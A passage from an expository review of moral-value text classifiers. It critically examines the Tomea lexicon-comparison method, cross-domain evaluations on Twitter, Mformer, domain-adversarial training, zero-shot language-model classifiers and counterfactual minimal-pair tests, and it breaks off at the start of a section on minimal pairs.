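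Liscio and colleagues attribute the Baltimore result to a shortage of labels. Few tweets in the Baltimore and hate-speech domains have any moral label, so the lexicons from these domains are poor. These two domains are the furthest from the others overall. The m-distances support this explanation. Purity alone contributes a fifth of the squared distance between Baltimore and Black Lives Matter, and only 40 Baltimore tweets have the purity label.

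### What the lexicons contain

The d-distance gives equal weight to all ten elements, including those with very few examples. The lexicons are more informative, because a researcher can read them and go back to the tweets. Liscio and colleagues selected some words with similar impacts in two domains and some with very different impacts. The last column of the table adds the number of tweets with the label in each domain, in the same order as the impacts.

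| Word | Moral element | Impact (z-score) | Tweets with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | fairness | Black Lives Matter 27.7, All Lives Matter 21.9 | 522, 515 |
| fraudulent | cheating | All Lives Matter 22.6, Black Lives Matter 16.0 | 505, 876 |
| treason | betrayal | Black Lives Matter 24.6, All Lives Matter 2.6 | 169, 40 |
| brotherhood | purity | All Lives Matter 26.9, Black Lives Matter 8.3 | 81, 108 |
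| embarrassing | degradation | Baltimore protests 27.2, Hurricane Sandy −0.1 | 28, 91 |

The two words with similar impacts across domains belong to labels with more than 500 tweets in both. The three words with very different impacts belong to labels with 81 tweets or fewer in at least one domain. Five hand-picked words are weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if the differences were due to chance.

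"Embarrassing" is the most doubtful case. Liscio and colleagues explain it by what they call anecdotal knowledge that the word has nothing to do with degradation in tweets about hurricane relief and more to do with it in tweets about the protests. That may be true, but Baltimore has only 28 degradation tweets, so a few that happened to contain the word could have had a large effect. The weight might instead come from the other domains, which the classifier trained on first. They include 941 degradation tweets from #MeToo, and the 28 from Baltimore may have done little to change what the classifier had already learned.

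"Brotherhood" is also odd because it affects purity here, although it belongs with loyalty by the definitions of Moral Foundations Theory. Perhaps people in the All Lives Matter debate speak of brotherhood as sacred, or perhaps many of them repeated a religious phrase containing the word and the classifier learned the phrase. Finding out would require reading the 81 tweets.

Some words noticeably affect different elements in different domains. "Looting" raises harm in All Lives Matter (3.5) and cheating in the election domain (6.4). "Crook" raises cheating in the election domain (3.1) and degradation in #MeToo (3.9). These values are small next to 27.7, but both words' differences plausibly reflect real differences in meaning. For example, looting in a riot hurts people, while looting by politicians exploits them.

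Liscio and colleagues give most attention to subversion. Words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" have a high impact on the subversion score in the All Lives Matter domain, while the high-impact words in the Black Lives Matter domain include "encourage" and "defiance". They conclude that people in the All Lives Matter domain see subversion as bad and people in the Black Lives Matter domain encourage it. One would hope to find such a difference in vocabulary if the classifiers had learned domain-specific language.

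The lexicons don't fully support the conclusion about attitudes. A lexicon contains words and weights, so "encourage" would get the same entry whether people wrote about encouraging defiance or about politicians who encourage rioters. The tweets that Liscio and colleagues quote only partly fit their reading. The Black Lives Matter tweet defends acts of defiance by distinguishing them from racist terrorism. But the writer of the All Lives Matter tweet supports civil disobedience and rejects only violence, pillage and mayhem, so the tweet doesn't plainly condemn subversion.

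Similar weights can also mislead. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, a study of politicians' speech, found that liberals and conservatives use the same moral terms with different meanings. "Equality", for example, could mean treating everyone alike regardless of race in All Lives Matter and ending the unequal treatment of Black people in Black Lives Matter. If the word signals fairness equally strongly in both domains, Tomea records agreement, even though the two groups may disagree about what fairness requires. Researchers have to compare the sentences around the word to find such differences.

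### Frequency, vocabulary and chance

Summed scores favour frequent words, so a word's impact can also differ between two classifiers that treat it identically. Suppose "treason" adds 0.40 to the betrayal score wherever it occurs, for both classifiers, but occurs in 3 tweets in one domain and 30 in the other. The summed impacts are 1.2 and 12. Converting to z-scores doesn't fix this, because it rescales the whole lexicon rather than individual words. A similar effect may explain the real figures for "treason", since All Lives Matter has 40 betrayal tweets and Black Lives Matter has 169.

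Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. A social scientist would count it as a real finding that people in one debate call things treason ten times as often as people in another. But this difference doesn't show whether the classifiers learned different meanings.

Frequent words also accumulate more noise in their totals. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that a function word like "the" can get a high total just because many small errors add up. Tomea keeps the plus and minus signs, so random errors partly cancel, but their sum still tends to grow with the square root of the number of occurrences. A word that occurs 2,500 times would carry about 50 times as much noise as a word that occurs once.

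Other methods correct for word frequency. *TopEx* (2023), which also compares models by their Shapley values, includes a weighting that removes the effect of word frequency from the totals. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) uses ranks instead of raw scores. A phrase gets points for ranking high within a document, and its total is divided by the number of documents counted plus a constant. Dividing by the number of documents keeps frequent phrases from gaining an automatic advantage, and the constant keeps a single lucky appearance from putting a phrase at the top.

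The cleanest test would be to run the Baltimore and Sandy classifiers on the same tweets. If both gave "embarrassing" similar scores, the difference in the lexicons would come from the tweets, not from what the classifiers had learned. Liscio and colleagues always pair a classifier with tweets from its own domain, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They have released the seven models, so anyone with the tweets can run the test.

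The m-distance has a problem of its own. Write $r$ for the typical difference between a word's two z-scores (strictly, the root mean square of the differences). The formula then reduces to

$$m=\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so the distance falls as the shared vocabulary grows, even if the classifiers agree no better about any word. Halving the number of shared words raises it by 41%. The largest published d-distance is only 1.48 times the smallest, and if $r$ were the same for all pairs, a 2.2-fold difference in shared vocabulary would be enough to produce that whole range.

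Liscio and colleagues divide by $n$ to give a smaller distance to pairs of domains with more words in common. Shared vocabulary is a reasonable part of domain similarity, but it can be measured by counting words, without a classifier or SHAP scores. They say only that $n$ is in the thousands, so a reader can't tell how much of a d-distance comes from vocabulary and how much from what the classifiers learned. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ would leave only the typical difference per word.

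Vocabulary can't fully explain the distances, though. The ten lexicons of a domain contain the same words with different weights, so $n$ is the same for all ten m-distances of a pair. If $n$ alone determined the distances, every moral element would rank the 21 pairs in the same order. But the Baltimore protests and the hate-speech domain are the closest pair for care (1.13) and the furthest apart for authority (2.31). Vocabulary also doesn't affect comparisons between elements within one pair, such as the finding that All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter differ more on subversion than on purity.

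The small distance between the two domains on care is still hard to interpret, because the hate-speech domain has only nine tweets labelled care. With so few examples, the distance is no evidence that people in the two domains express care in the same way.

Squaring the differences also gives a few extreme words a large influence. For degradation, the m-distance between the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy is 1.40, or 0.0140 before multiplication by 100. If the two domains share 3,000 words, the squared differences sum to (0.0140 × 3,000)², or 1,764. The difference for "embarrassing" is 27.3, which contributes 27.3², or 745, about 42% of the total. With 5,000 shared words it would contribute 15%, still a substantial share for one word whose weight may come from a handful of tweets.

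The study also lacks a baseline. Liscio and colleagues note that two datasets from the same domain would probably not have a d-distance of 0, but they don't measure the actual value. They could split the Black Lives Matter tweets at random into two halves, train a classifier on each and compute the distance between them. A distance of 2 would indicate that the 4.64 between Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter reflects a real difference, while a distance of 4.5 would mean that most of the 4.64 is noise. Retraining on the same tweets with a different random seed would also help, since two classifiers can reach similar scores with somewhat different weights. The seven models took seven hours to train on one graphics card, so neither check would take long.

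### The crowd study

Liscio and colleagues tested whether people's similarity judgments matched Tomea's results. They plotted the ten most impactful words in each moral lexicon as bubbles, with larger bubbles for higher impact. Participants saw three plots for one moral element, from domains A, B and C, and rated whether A was more similar to B or to C on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

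With each of the seven domains as A, there are 15 ways to choose B and C from the other six. This makes 105 combinations per moral element and 1,050 in total. Three people judged each combination. Of 186 participants recruited online, 159 passed the control tasks, in which A and B were identical.

To compare these answers with Tomea's distances, Liscio and colleagues first subtracted the m-distance between A and C from the m-distance between A and B. For fairness, All Lives Matter is 1.49 from Black Lives Matter and 2.17 from the Baltimore protests, a difference of −0.68. By Tomea's measure, All Lives Matter is therefore more similar to Black Lives Matter than to the protests. They then computed the rank correlation between these differences and the average human answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that both had the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

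The participants agreed fairly well, scoring 0.66 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation between their answers and Tomea's distances averaged 0.4. It varied only from 0.31 to 0.50 with the domain in position A, but much more with the moral element. It was 0.74 for fairness, 0.63 for betrayal and 0.57 for harm, but 0.23 for cheating, 0.20 for authority and −0.05 for purity. The amount of labelled data explains little of this variation, since the number of tweets per element had a correlation of only 0.24 with these results. Liscio and colleagues suggest that some elements are harder to identify in text, or that their expression differs too little between domains for people to notice.

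The study tests the last step of the method, in which Tomea computes the distance between two lexicons. This distance sums over thousands of words, most of them nearly irrelevant, so it might not have matched anything a person could see. Participants saw only the top ten words per domain, so a positive correlation shows that the distance reflects something visible in those words.

Comparing Tomea's results with people's judgments doesn't test whether the lexicons are any good. The participants never saw the tweets, and Liscio and colleagues didn't ask them whether the words expressed fairness or betrayal. If two classifiers had both learned to rely on the same street name, their bubble plots would look alike and their m-distance would tend to be small, so the participants' judgments and Tomea's results would both indicate that the two domains were similar.

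When the hate-speech domain was in position A, for example, the correlation for fairness was 0.80, one of the highest in the study. But that domain had only four fairness tweets, so the people and the formula must have agreed about something other than how the domain expresses fairness.

A low correlation is also ambiguous, because people and Tomea use different information. A person can see that "fraud" and "fraudulent" mean nearly the same thing, while Tomea may treat them as unrelated words. Some of the ten words in a bubble plot may not occur in the other domain. Those words influence the person but have no effect on the m-distance.

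The judgements also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each moral element has only seven bubble plots and 21 distances, and every distance is used in ten of the combinations. The 0.74 for fairness is therefore based on comparisons among seven short lists of words, and it could change noticeably if one more domain were added.

### Distance and performance on other domains

For the second evaluation, Liscio and colleagues tested each of the seven classifiers on the six domains it wasn't trained on and compared its scores with the d-distances. If two domains express morality similarly, a classifier trained on one should do well on the other. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The rank correlation was −0.79, meaning that smaller distances tended to go with higher scores.

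A poster for *What does a Classifier Learn about Morality?* by Liscio, Araque and colleagues cites this correlation as evidence that Tomea's quantitative comparisons are reliable. But the two domains with few moral labels, Baltimore and hate speech, have a large influence on it. Both combine large distances with low scores, and at least one of them appears in 22 of the 42 combinations of training and test domain. Recomputing the correlation from the published tables gives −0.79 for all 42 combinations, as reported, but about −0.31 for the 20 without these domains.

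Liscio and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each classifier. It ranges from −0.54 to −1.0 for five classifiers but is positive for the Baltimore classifier (0.43) and the hate-speech classifier (0.31), which tended to score higher on more distant domains. Liscio and colleagues attribute the positive correlations to label imbalance and poor performance. This is plausible, but with six test domains per classifier, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

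Some test domains are harder than others for every classifier, which makes these correlations harder to interpret. Scores on the hate-speech tweets lie between 0.107 and 0.128 whichever domain came last in training, and scores on Black Lives Matter never fall below 0.645. A fairer comparison fixes the test domain and identifies which classifier does best on it, as the next table does with the published scores. The last column shows a simple alternative that ignores Tomea and always uses the domain with the most balanced labels, which is #MeToo, or Black Lives Matter when #MeToo is the test domain.

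| Test domain | Nearest by d-distance | Highest score | Most balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter, 0.740 | Black Lives Matter, 0.740 | #MeToo, 0.715 |
| Baltimore protests | 2016 election, 0.536 | #MeToo, 0.562 | #MeToo, 0.562 |
| Black Lives Matter | All Lives Matter, 0.837 | Hurricane Sandy, 0.880 | #MeToo, 0.844 |
| Hate speech | 2016 election, 0.119 | Black Lives Matter, 0.128 | #MeToo, 0.115 |
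| 2016 election | Hurricane Sandy, 0.721 | Black Lives Matter, 0.755 | #MeToo, 0.729 |
| #MeToo | 2016 election, 0.670 | Hurricane Sandy, 0.677 | Black Lives Matter, 0.643 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 2016 election, 0.675 | #MeToo, 0.723 | #MeToo, 0.723 |
| Average | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.619 |

The nearest domain is the best choice in only one of seven cases. For Black Lives Matter, for example, the nearest domain is All Lives Matter, but the election, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy classifiers all score higher. Still, the nearest domain is usually close to the best, and it averages 0.614, against 0.556 for a domain picked at random. The d-distance is therefore somewhat informative about performance, but the number of usable labels is about as informative, since the last column averages 0.619.

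The two-stage training also limits what the test scores show. According to the paper's description, each classifier had already trained on the six domains on which Liscio and colleagues then tested it. The tweets were therefore not new to it, and the scores do not measure out-of-domain performance in the strict sense, which requires testing on a domain the classifier has never trained on.

The scores also suggest that classifiers from other domains had already been trained on the labelled tweets used to test them. In all seven domains, the best classifier from another domain scores higher than the domain's own, which would be strange if it had not been trained on those tweets. On the Hurricane Sandy tweets, the #MeToo classifier scores 0.723, while the Sandy classifier scores 0.539 on the tenth of the Sandy tweets kept out of its training. For the Baltimore protests, the figures are 0.562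 and 0.321. Small test sets may explain part of the gap, since a tenth of the Baltimore tweets contains only about two labelled authority.

The scores therefore mostly measure how much the classifier retained from the first stage of training after the second. The correlation suggests that a final stage on a similar domain overwrites less of what the classifier had learned. This result is sensible and may be useful to someone adding a new domain to an existing classifier, but it doesn't establish that a small d-distance predicts good results on unseen tweets.

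Even a perfect correlation would have limited practical value, because Tomea needs a labelled dataset and a trained classifier for each domain. A researcher who already has labelled tweets from the new domain can test the old classifier on them directly. Unlike test scores, however, the lexicons can show which words the classifiers weight differently.

### Limits and later work

Liscio and colleagues consider the lexicons most useful for someone deciding whether to reuse a classifier in a new domain. They advise reading the lexicons first, because small but critical differences between domains may not affect the distances. They also say their word examples may not be significant in themselves and could change with more data.

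The Tomea paper's other caveats concern its data. All the tweets are in English and mostly about American topics, and Twitter users don't represent the general population. Participants in the crowd study lived mostly in Europe and weren't required to know the events in question. It is not yet known whether Tomea works with longer texts or with languages that have more word forms. The paper also mentions that an authoritarian government could misuse the method to find repressed minorities by looking for moral language that differs from the expected kind.

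The method assigns one weight to each word for each moral element, so it can't express a rule such as "'defiance' signals subversion when it is directed at the police". Liscio and colleagues propose adding rule-based explanations to express such rules. They also suggest counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the text that would change the label.

Later work seems to cite Tomea more often than it uses it. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), makes it one step in a larger project in which software identifies the values relevant to a decision, finds them in what people write and estimates how each person ranks them. He argues that software alone may get this wrong because people's priorities are often implicit, and that people should take part.

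*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (2024) describes Tomea favourably but prefers methods that need no labelled training tweets, arguing that these carry over to new domains and aren't biased by particular training data. Such methods avoid the problem of a classifier learning chance patterns from 28 tweets. They can still rely on surface cues, because a language model also learns associations between events and moral words from its general training text, and these are harder to trace to a particular set of examples.

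## Tests on domains the classifier was not trained on

Researchers can look for reliance on surface cues by training a classifier on some domains and testing it on another. For example, if a classifier treats "Sandy" as a sign of care, that rule does not help it classify tweets about an election. A low score might only mean that the new domain's texts are hard, so researchers compare it with the score of a classifier trained on labelled texts from that domain. Tomea's evaluation did not include such a test because its classifiers had been trained on every domain.

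### Seven domains, four ways of training

Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) had made this comparison a year earlier in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, using BERT and the same seven Twitter domains. Each domain was the target in turn, with the other six as the source. They trained one classifier on the source only, one on the target only, one on the source and then the target (fine-tuning), and one on both together. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100, on target tweets kept out of training.

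| Target domain | Source only | Target only | Source, then target | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 57.9 | 56.8 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Baltimore protests | 29.2 | 23.5 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| Black Lives Matter | 75.3 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Hate speech | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 2016 US election | 54.8 | 52.6 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| #MeToo | 51.3 | 55.9 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 38.6 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
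| Average | 45.1 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 53.3 |

The source-only classifiers clearly learned something that carries over to new domains, since labelling every tweet nonmoral would average only 5.6. On average they come within 1.6 points of the target-only classifiers, and in three domains they do better. But they trained on about 30,000 tweets, while the target-only classifiers trained on about 4,500, with only a handful of examples for some labels. The fine-tuned classifiers are a fairer standard because they trained on both source and target tweets. The source-only classifiers score 9.1 points lower than these on average. The gap is largest for Hurricane Sandy, at 17 points, perhaps because no other domain concerns a natural disaster.

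The results look weaker on micro F1, which gives common labels more weight. The source-only classifier scored 63.2 on the Baltimore tweets, while labelling every tweet nonmoral would score 64.8. On the hate-speech tweets, labelling everything nonmoral would score 92.2, and even a classifier trained on that domain only matched it. These two domains provide almost no evidence about whether a classifier has learned a value.

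Fine-tuning a classifier on 10% of the new domain's labelled tweets worked about as well as training one from scratch on 90% of them. When classifiers trained only on other domains made errors on the new one, no annotator had agreed with the prediction in 40% of cases, compared with 20% for classifiers trained on the new domain. Disagreement among annotators therefore can't explain all of the drop in performance on new domains.

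Fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at an earlier task as it learns a new one. After fine-tuning on the target, the average macro F1 on the six source domains fell from 66.1 to 54.9. The fall was about 7 points when the target was Black Lives Matter and 25 when it was hate speech. The classifiers got worse mostly by missing values. Moral tweets labelled nonmoral made up 26% of their errors on the source domains before fine-tuning and 39% afterwards.

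This loss may be smaller than it seems. Most hate-speech tweets are nonmoral, so the classifier may have learned mainly to assign fewer values, while still ranking moral tweets above nonmoral ones. If so, lowering the thresholds for assigning a value would recover much of the lost score.

### Vignettes, arguments and rules of thumb

All seven domains come from Twitter, and one team labelled them with one guide. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* tested a larger change of domain. Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one per moral foundation, built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its training data were tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles. Each classifier merges virtue and vice, so care and harm count as one label.

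AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the value than to a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On unseen texts from the training sources, Mformer had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.85 for each foundation. It was then tested on four other datasets without further training.

One test set consists of 115 vignettes that psychologists wrote, each describing someone who violates a moral foundation. Mformer scored 0.95 for authority but 0.75 for loyalty. On 320 arguments from debate websites, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Its scores were generally lower on two large collections of rules of thumb about how to behave, ranging from 0.70 to 0.80 on one and from 0.65 to 0.75 on the other. Mformer beat word counting and simpler classifiers in almost every comparison.

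The vignettes are a good test of whether a classifier recognises a value in new words, because they describe actions and rarely name the value. In one, a politician uses "federal tax dollars" to extend his home. However, the word "tax" alone might raise the fairness score, since the Reddit comment that Mformer scored highest for fairness is a complaint about money being taxed again and again.

Mformer's developers suspect that the low scores on the rules of thumb come from poor labels. They point to "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war", which scored high for fairness although annotators had not given it that label. The annotators may have overlooked the fairness content, but a classifier that responds only to the word "unjust" would make the same prediction.

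Labels seem to matter a great deal. Mformer scored lower on news sentences (0.71 to 0.75), which were part of its training data, than on the unfamiliar debate arguments. Its developers attribute the low scores to how they derived the news labels. Annotators had highlighted passages in whole articles, and the developers then gave the label to every sentence that overlapped a highlight.

### Training a model to ignore the dataset

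Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, tried to prevent a classifier from relying on features specific to one dataset. From BERT's list of numbers for a text, one classifier predicts the moral elements and another predicts which dataset the text came from. Training improves both classifiers, but it also changes BERT so that the second one does worse. If this works, the numbers no longer reveal the dataset. This is called domain-adversarial training. The quantity that BERT's training minimises is

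$$L=L^{MF}-\lambda^{D}L^{D}+\lambda^{rec}L^{rec}+\lambda^{trans}L^{trans}$$

Here $L^{MF}$ is the error in predicting moral elements and $L^{D}$ is the error in predicting the dataset. The minus sign means that BERT is trained to make the dataset harder to identify. The last two terms keep the numbers close to BERT's original ones, since removing too much information about the dataset can also remove useful information. The $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. The method needs texts from the new domain, but no labels for them.

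Guo and colleagues also corrected for rare labels, multiplying the penalty for missing a label by the ratio of training texts without it to texts with it. If 50 of 1,000 texts have the label, a miss counts 19 times as much.

The experiments used four datasets: the Twitter corpus, tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of Congress, and news articles. When classifiers were trained on three and tested on the fourth, adversarial training to hide which dataset a text came from raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03 over plain BERT. Adding the correction for rare labels raised it by another 0.05 to 0.10. No experiment tested the correction on its own, so part of its effect could depend on the adversarial training.

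Some of the gain is also less impressive than it looks. One test used the COVID-19 tweets for training and 370 congressional tweets for testing, 36 of which had the authority label. The full model found 97% of these, but only 12% of its authority labels were right, so it must have assigned authority to roughly 290 of the 370 tweets. The correction raised the model's F1 on this sample from 0.24 to 0.33, but by the published counts, a rule that gives every tweet all ten labels would score about 0.28.

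*MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) later trained classifiers on two of three platforms (Twitter, Reddit and Facebook) and tested them on the third. Domain-adversarial training again did better than simply pooling the data, but only about as well as GPT-4, which had no labelled examples. Mformer was given plain training on varied sources because this is simpler and makes it easier to add a new domain.

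### Methods that need no labelled examples

*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* compared RoBERTa classifiers with two methods that use no labelled examples, testing them on three parts of the Reddit corpus (everyday life, US politics and French politics). One method asked GPT-3 which foundations a comment reflects. The other used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and checked whether the comment implied a sentence such as "This text conveys the moral values of fairness".

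The paper favours methods without training labels, but the trained classifiers mostly scored higher in its tests. Each of the three RoBERTa classifiers was trained on one topic and tested on the other two. They beat GPT-3 in five of the six combinations. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and GPT-3's ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. The exception was the classifier trained on everyday life, which scored 0.65 on French politics, against 0.69 for GPT-3.

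These averages depend heavily on the nonmoral label, which makes up three quarters of the labels in French politics. The classifier trained on US politics scored 0.75 there overall and was good at recognising comments without moral content, but of the five moral foundations, it scored only 0.23 for care, 0.06 for authority and 0.05 for purity. The paper gives no score for classifiers trained and tested on the same topic, so it is unknown how much performance drops on a new one.

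GPT-3 is now a very old model, and newer models give different results. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that GPT-4o-mini does better when one prompt asks about all five foundations together than when each is asked about separately. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43. Adding definitions to the prompt did not significantly improve performance, which suggests that the model relied mainly on what it had already learned about these values.

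Fu and Rizoiu (September 2026) introduced CHARM in *Less Is Moral*. CHARM is a classifier built on an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on 30% of Mformer's three training sources, plus tweets in which annotators had marked the words that justify each label. CHARM also uses a hate-speech prediction and scores from a dictionary of words about forms of cooperation, such as family duties and reciprocity. The table gives the average AUC from their comparison. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had trained on labelled texts from Mformer's three sources.

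| Test set | Mformer | GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sources used to train Mformer and CHARM* | | | | |
| Twitter corpus | 0.89 | 0.77 | – | 0.87 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.84 | 0.80 | – | 0.91 |
| News sentences | 0.72 | 0.68 | – | 0.83 |
| *New to every model's moral training* | | | | |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb, everyday life | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
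| Rules of thumb, chatbot answers | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.78 | – | 0.82 |

Mformer beats the prompted model on all three sources it trained on but loses on all five new datasets, so part of what it learned applies only to its training sources. The two GPT-4o-mini columns are more direct evidence because they compare versions of the same model. Fine-tuning slightly lowered its score on all four new datasets with results for both versions. However, these test sets are public, so GPT-4o-mini's general training text may have included some of them.

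CHARM beats Mformer on every new dataset and performs about as well as the prompted model overall. Its size alone doesn't explain its lead over Mformer, because a version with the same language model but without the three additions had a lower F1 than Mformer on the arguments, vignettes and rules of thumb. Removing only the cooperation scores cut F1 from 0.54 to 0.43 on the arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes. The cooperation scores may help in new domains because they come from a fixed word list, which isn't affected by surface cues in the training texts.

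Fu and Rizoiu also applied CHARM to COVID-19 tweets. To check its predictions, three annotators labelled 100 tweets without seeing them. Against the annotators' majority labels, CHARM had an AUC of 0.84 but an average precision of 0.56. Average precision is high only if nearly all the top-ranked tweets for a value express it, so CHARM's scores are better suited to comparing large groups of tweets than to identifying individual ones. With 100 tweets, the figures for rare values may rest on only a few examples. The check also doesn't show which words CHARM relied on.

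### Four causes of a fall in score

A classifier can score lower in a new domain because it relied on surface cues, because people there express the value differently, because the labels occur at different frequencies, or because different annotators or instructions produced the labels. Only the first is clearly a failure to learn the value. Testing for each cause requires a comparison that changes only one factor.

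| Cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Surface cues | Train with and without the words that readers who know the old domain say don't express the value, and see how much the fall shrinks |
| Different expressions | Within the new domain, compare texts that such readers say use local expressions with texts that express the value in general terms |
| Label frequencies | Resample the new texts until each label is as common as in training, and test again |
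| Annotators or instructions | Have one team label texts from both domains with one guide, then train and test on those labels |

The comparisons for cues and expressions need readers who know the domain, because no one can tell from scores alone whether a name like "Freddie Gray" is an accidental cue or a local expression of injustice.

The best evidence about cues comes from a filter that Guo and colleagues tested. It discards training texts that a very simple classifier can already label, on the theory that these contain the most obvious cues. Discarding half of the Twitter corpus raised BERT's F1 on COVID-19 tweets from 0.49 to 0.61, but when the training texts were news articles, the filter lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23. The filter may also discard plain statements such as "It's so unfair!", which are easy to label because they do express the value.

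Label frequencies affect F1 much more than AUC, because AUC measures how often the classifier scores a text with the value above one without it, regardless of how many there are of each. If F1 falls in a new domain and AUC doesn't, the classifier still ranks texts as well as before, and a new threshold may be enough. Readers can't rule this out when a study reports only F1.

Instructions and labelling rules can affect the labels even when the texts are the same. Mformer's developers labelled a tweet with a foundation if any annotator had chosen it, so 41% of the Twitter corpus was labelled as care or harm. The share is at most 19% under the majority labels that Liscio and colleagues used.

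Differences between labels may also explain why the classifiers in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) lost 14.9% of micro F1 going from Twitter to Reddit, but only 1.5% in the other direction. In the Twitter corpus, "care" covers only the virtue, and the researchers excluded tweets with the separate label "harm". In the Reddit corpus, "care" covers both the virtue and harm. A classifier trained on the tweets would never have learned that complaints about harm count as care, while one trained on Reddit would have seen both. This could produce the difference in losses even if people on the two platforms expressed care in the same way.

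Real differences in how values are expressed are the hardest explanation to demonstrate. Fine-tuning on 10% of a new domain's tweets helps, which fits this explanation, but those tweets also teach the classifier the domain's label frequencies and surface cues. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, examined changes in moral values and language across social movements. But because every movement has its own names and places, the words can differ even when people express a value in the same way.

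### Whether a classifier should ignore the domain

Domain-adversarial training removes features that reveal the source of a text. This is useful for building a classifier for a new debate that has no labelled texts, since names and hashtags from old debates won't help there. It also suits a social scientist who wants to compare how often people appeal to care in two debates. If the classifier used different signs of care in each debate, a difference in the counts could come from the classifier rather than the people.

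But context-specific expressions also reveal which domain a text comes from. Liscio and colleagues give the example of "taxes", which may be linked to authority in a libertarian blog and to community in a socialist one. Safety means seat belts in a discussion of driving and face masks in one about COVID-19. A classifier that has learned these differences must represent something about the domain, and the adversarial term penalises that information even when it helps to express a value. To learn what people in one debate mean by their words, it is better to label some of their texts and fine-tune the classifier on them, even if it then gets worse on other debates.

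The values expressed in a text can also indicate its source. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of the COVID-19 tweets and 10% of the congressional tweets express care. Whether a tweet expresses care would then help predict its source, so removing all information about the source would also remove some information about care. Guo and colleagues partly compensate by including each text's dataset as an input to the moral classifier. But when a new domain has no labels, the classifier has no examples from which to learn how that input relates to the values expressed.

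As a compromise, Huang and colleagues give more weight to training texts whose language resembles that of the new domain. The classifier then learns more from relevant examples without having to remove information about where they came from. It can still miss an expression that occurs only in the new domain, or keep relying on a surface cue that both domains share.

If most texts in a new domain express care in general terms, domain-adversarial training may raise the classifier's average score even as it makes the classifier miss the few expressions of care specific to that domain. To detect this, researchers would have to score the texts with those expressions separately.

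## Experiments that change the wording or the surrounding text

When a classifier does worse in a new domain, the names, expressions, label frequencies and annotators may all have changed at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop. To avoid this problem, a researcher can change one thing in a text and run the same classifier on both versions. Any difference in the output then comes from the edit.

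Attribution methods also edit texts when they mask words, but a tweet with masked words has no correct label. If the researcher writes a complete new sentence instead, people can say which values it expresses, and the researcher can check whether the classifier's answer is correct.

Two versions of a text that differ in one respect form a minimal pair, and a text together with several such edited versions forms a contrast set. An edited version is often called a counterfactual because it shows the text as it would be if one thing were different. Editing texts this way became common around 2020 in other language tasks, such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. An annotator changes a few words to make a favourable review unfavourable, and the classifier should change its answer too.

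### Three kinds of edit

The examples in the table are invented. In the last row, the classifier sees both sentences but labels only "This has to stop."

| Edit | Original | Edited version | A model that learned the value | A model that learned the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the value, replace the telling word | The landlord cheated her out of her deposit. | The landlord kept her deposit and made up the damage. | Labels both as cheating | Drops the label |
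| Keep the word, change its moral meaning | He betrayed his comrades. | He betrayed his nervousness. | Drops the betrayal label | Labels both as betrayal |
| Keep the sentence, change what surrounds it | They are evicting families with newborn babies. This has to stop. | Tourists are climbing on the altar in swimwear. This has to stop. | Changes the label from harm to degradation | Gives the same label twice |

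A bad classifier can pass any one of these tests. A classifier that labels every text as cheating will pass when the researcher replaces "cheated", and one that copies the topic of the previous sentence will label "This has to stop" correctly after both openings. To detect this copying, the researcher can put "The office opens at nine" in the same position. That sentence should get no label after either opening.

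Researchers should report how many pairs a classifier gets entirely right, as well as its accuracy on individual texts. On 100 pairs like the one with "betrayed", a classifier that relies only on that word gets one text in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50%, but it gets both texts right in none of the pairs. Researchers should also report how far the score moved, because at a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, while a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

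### Minimal pairs with and without "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studies language models that complete moral judgments. It uses minimal pairs, which here are phrases that differ in one to three tokens. For example, someone comforts a crying child in one phrase and mocks the child in the other.

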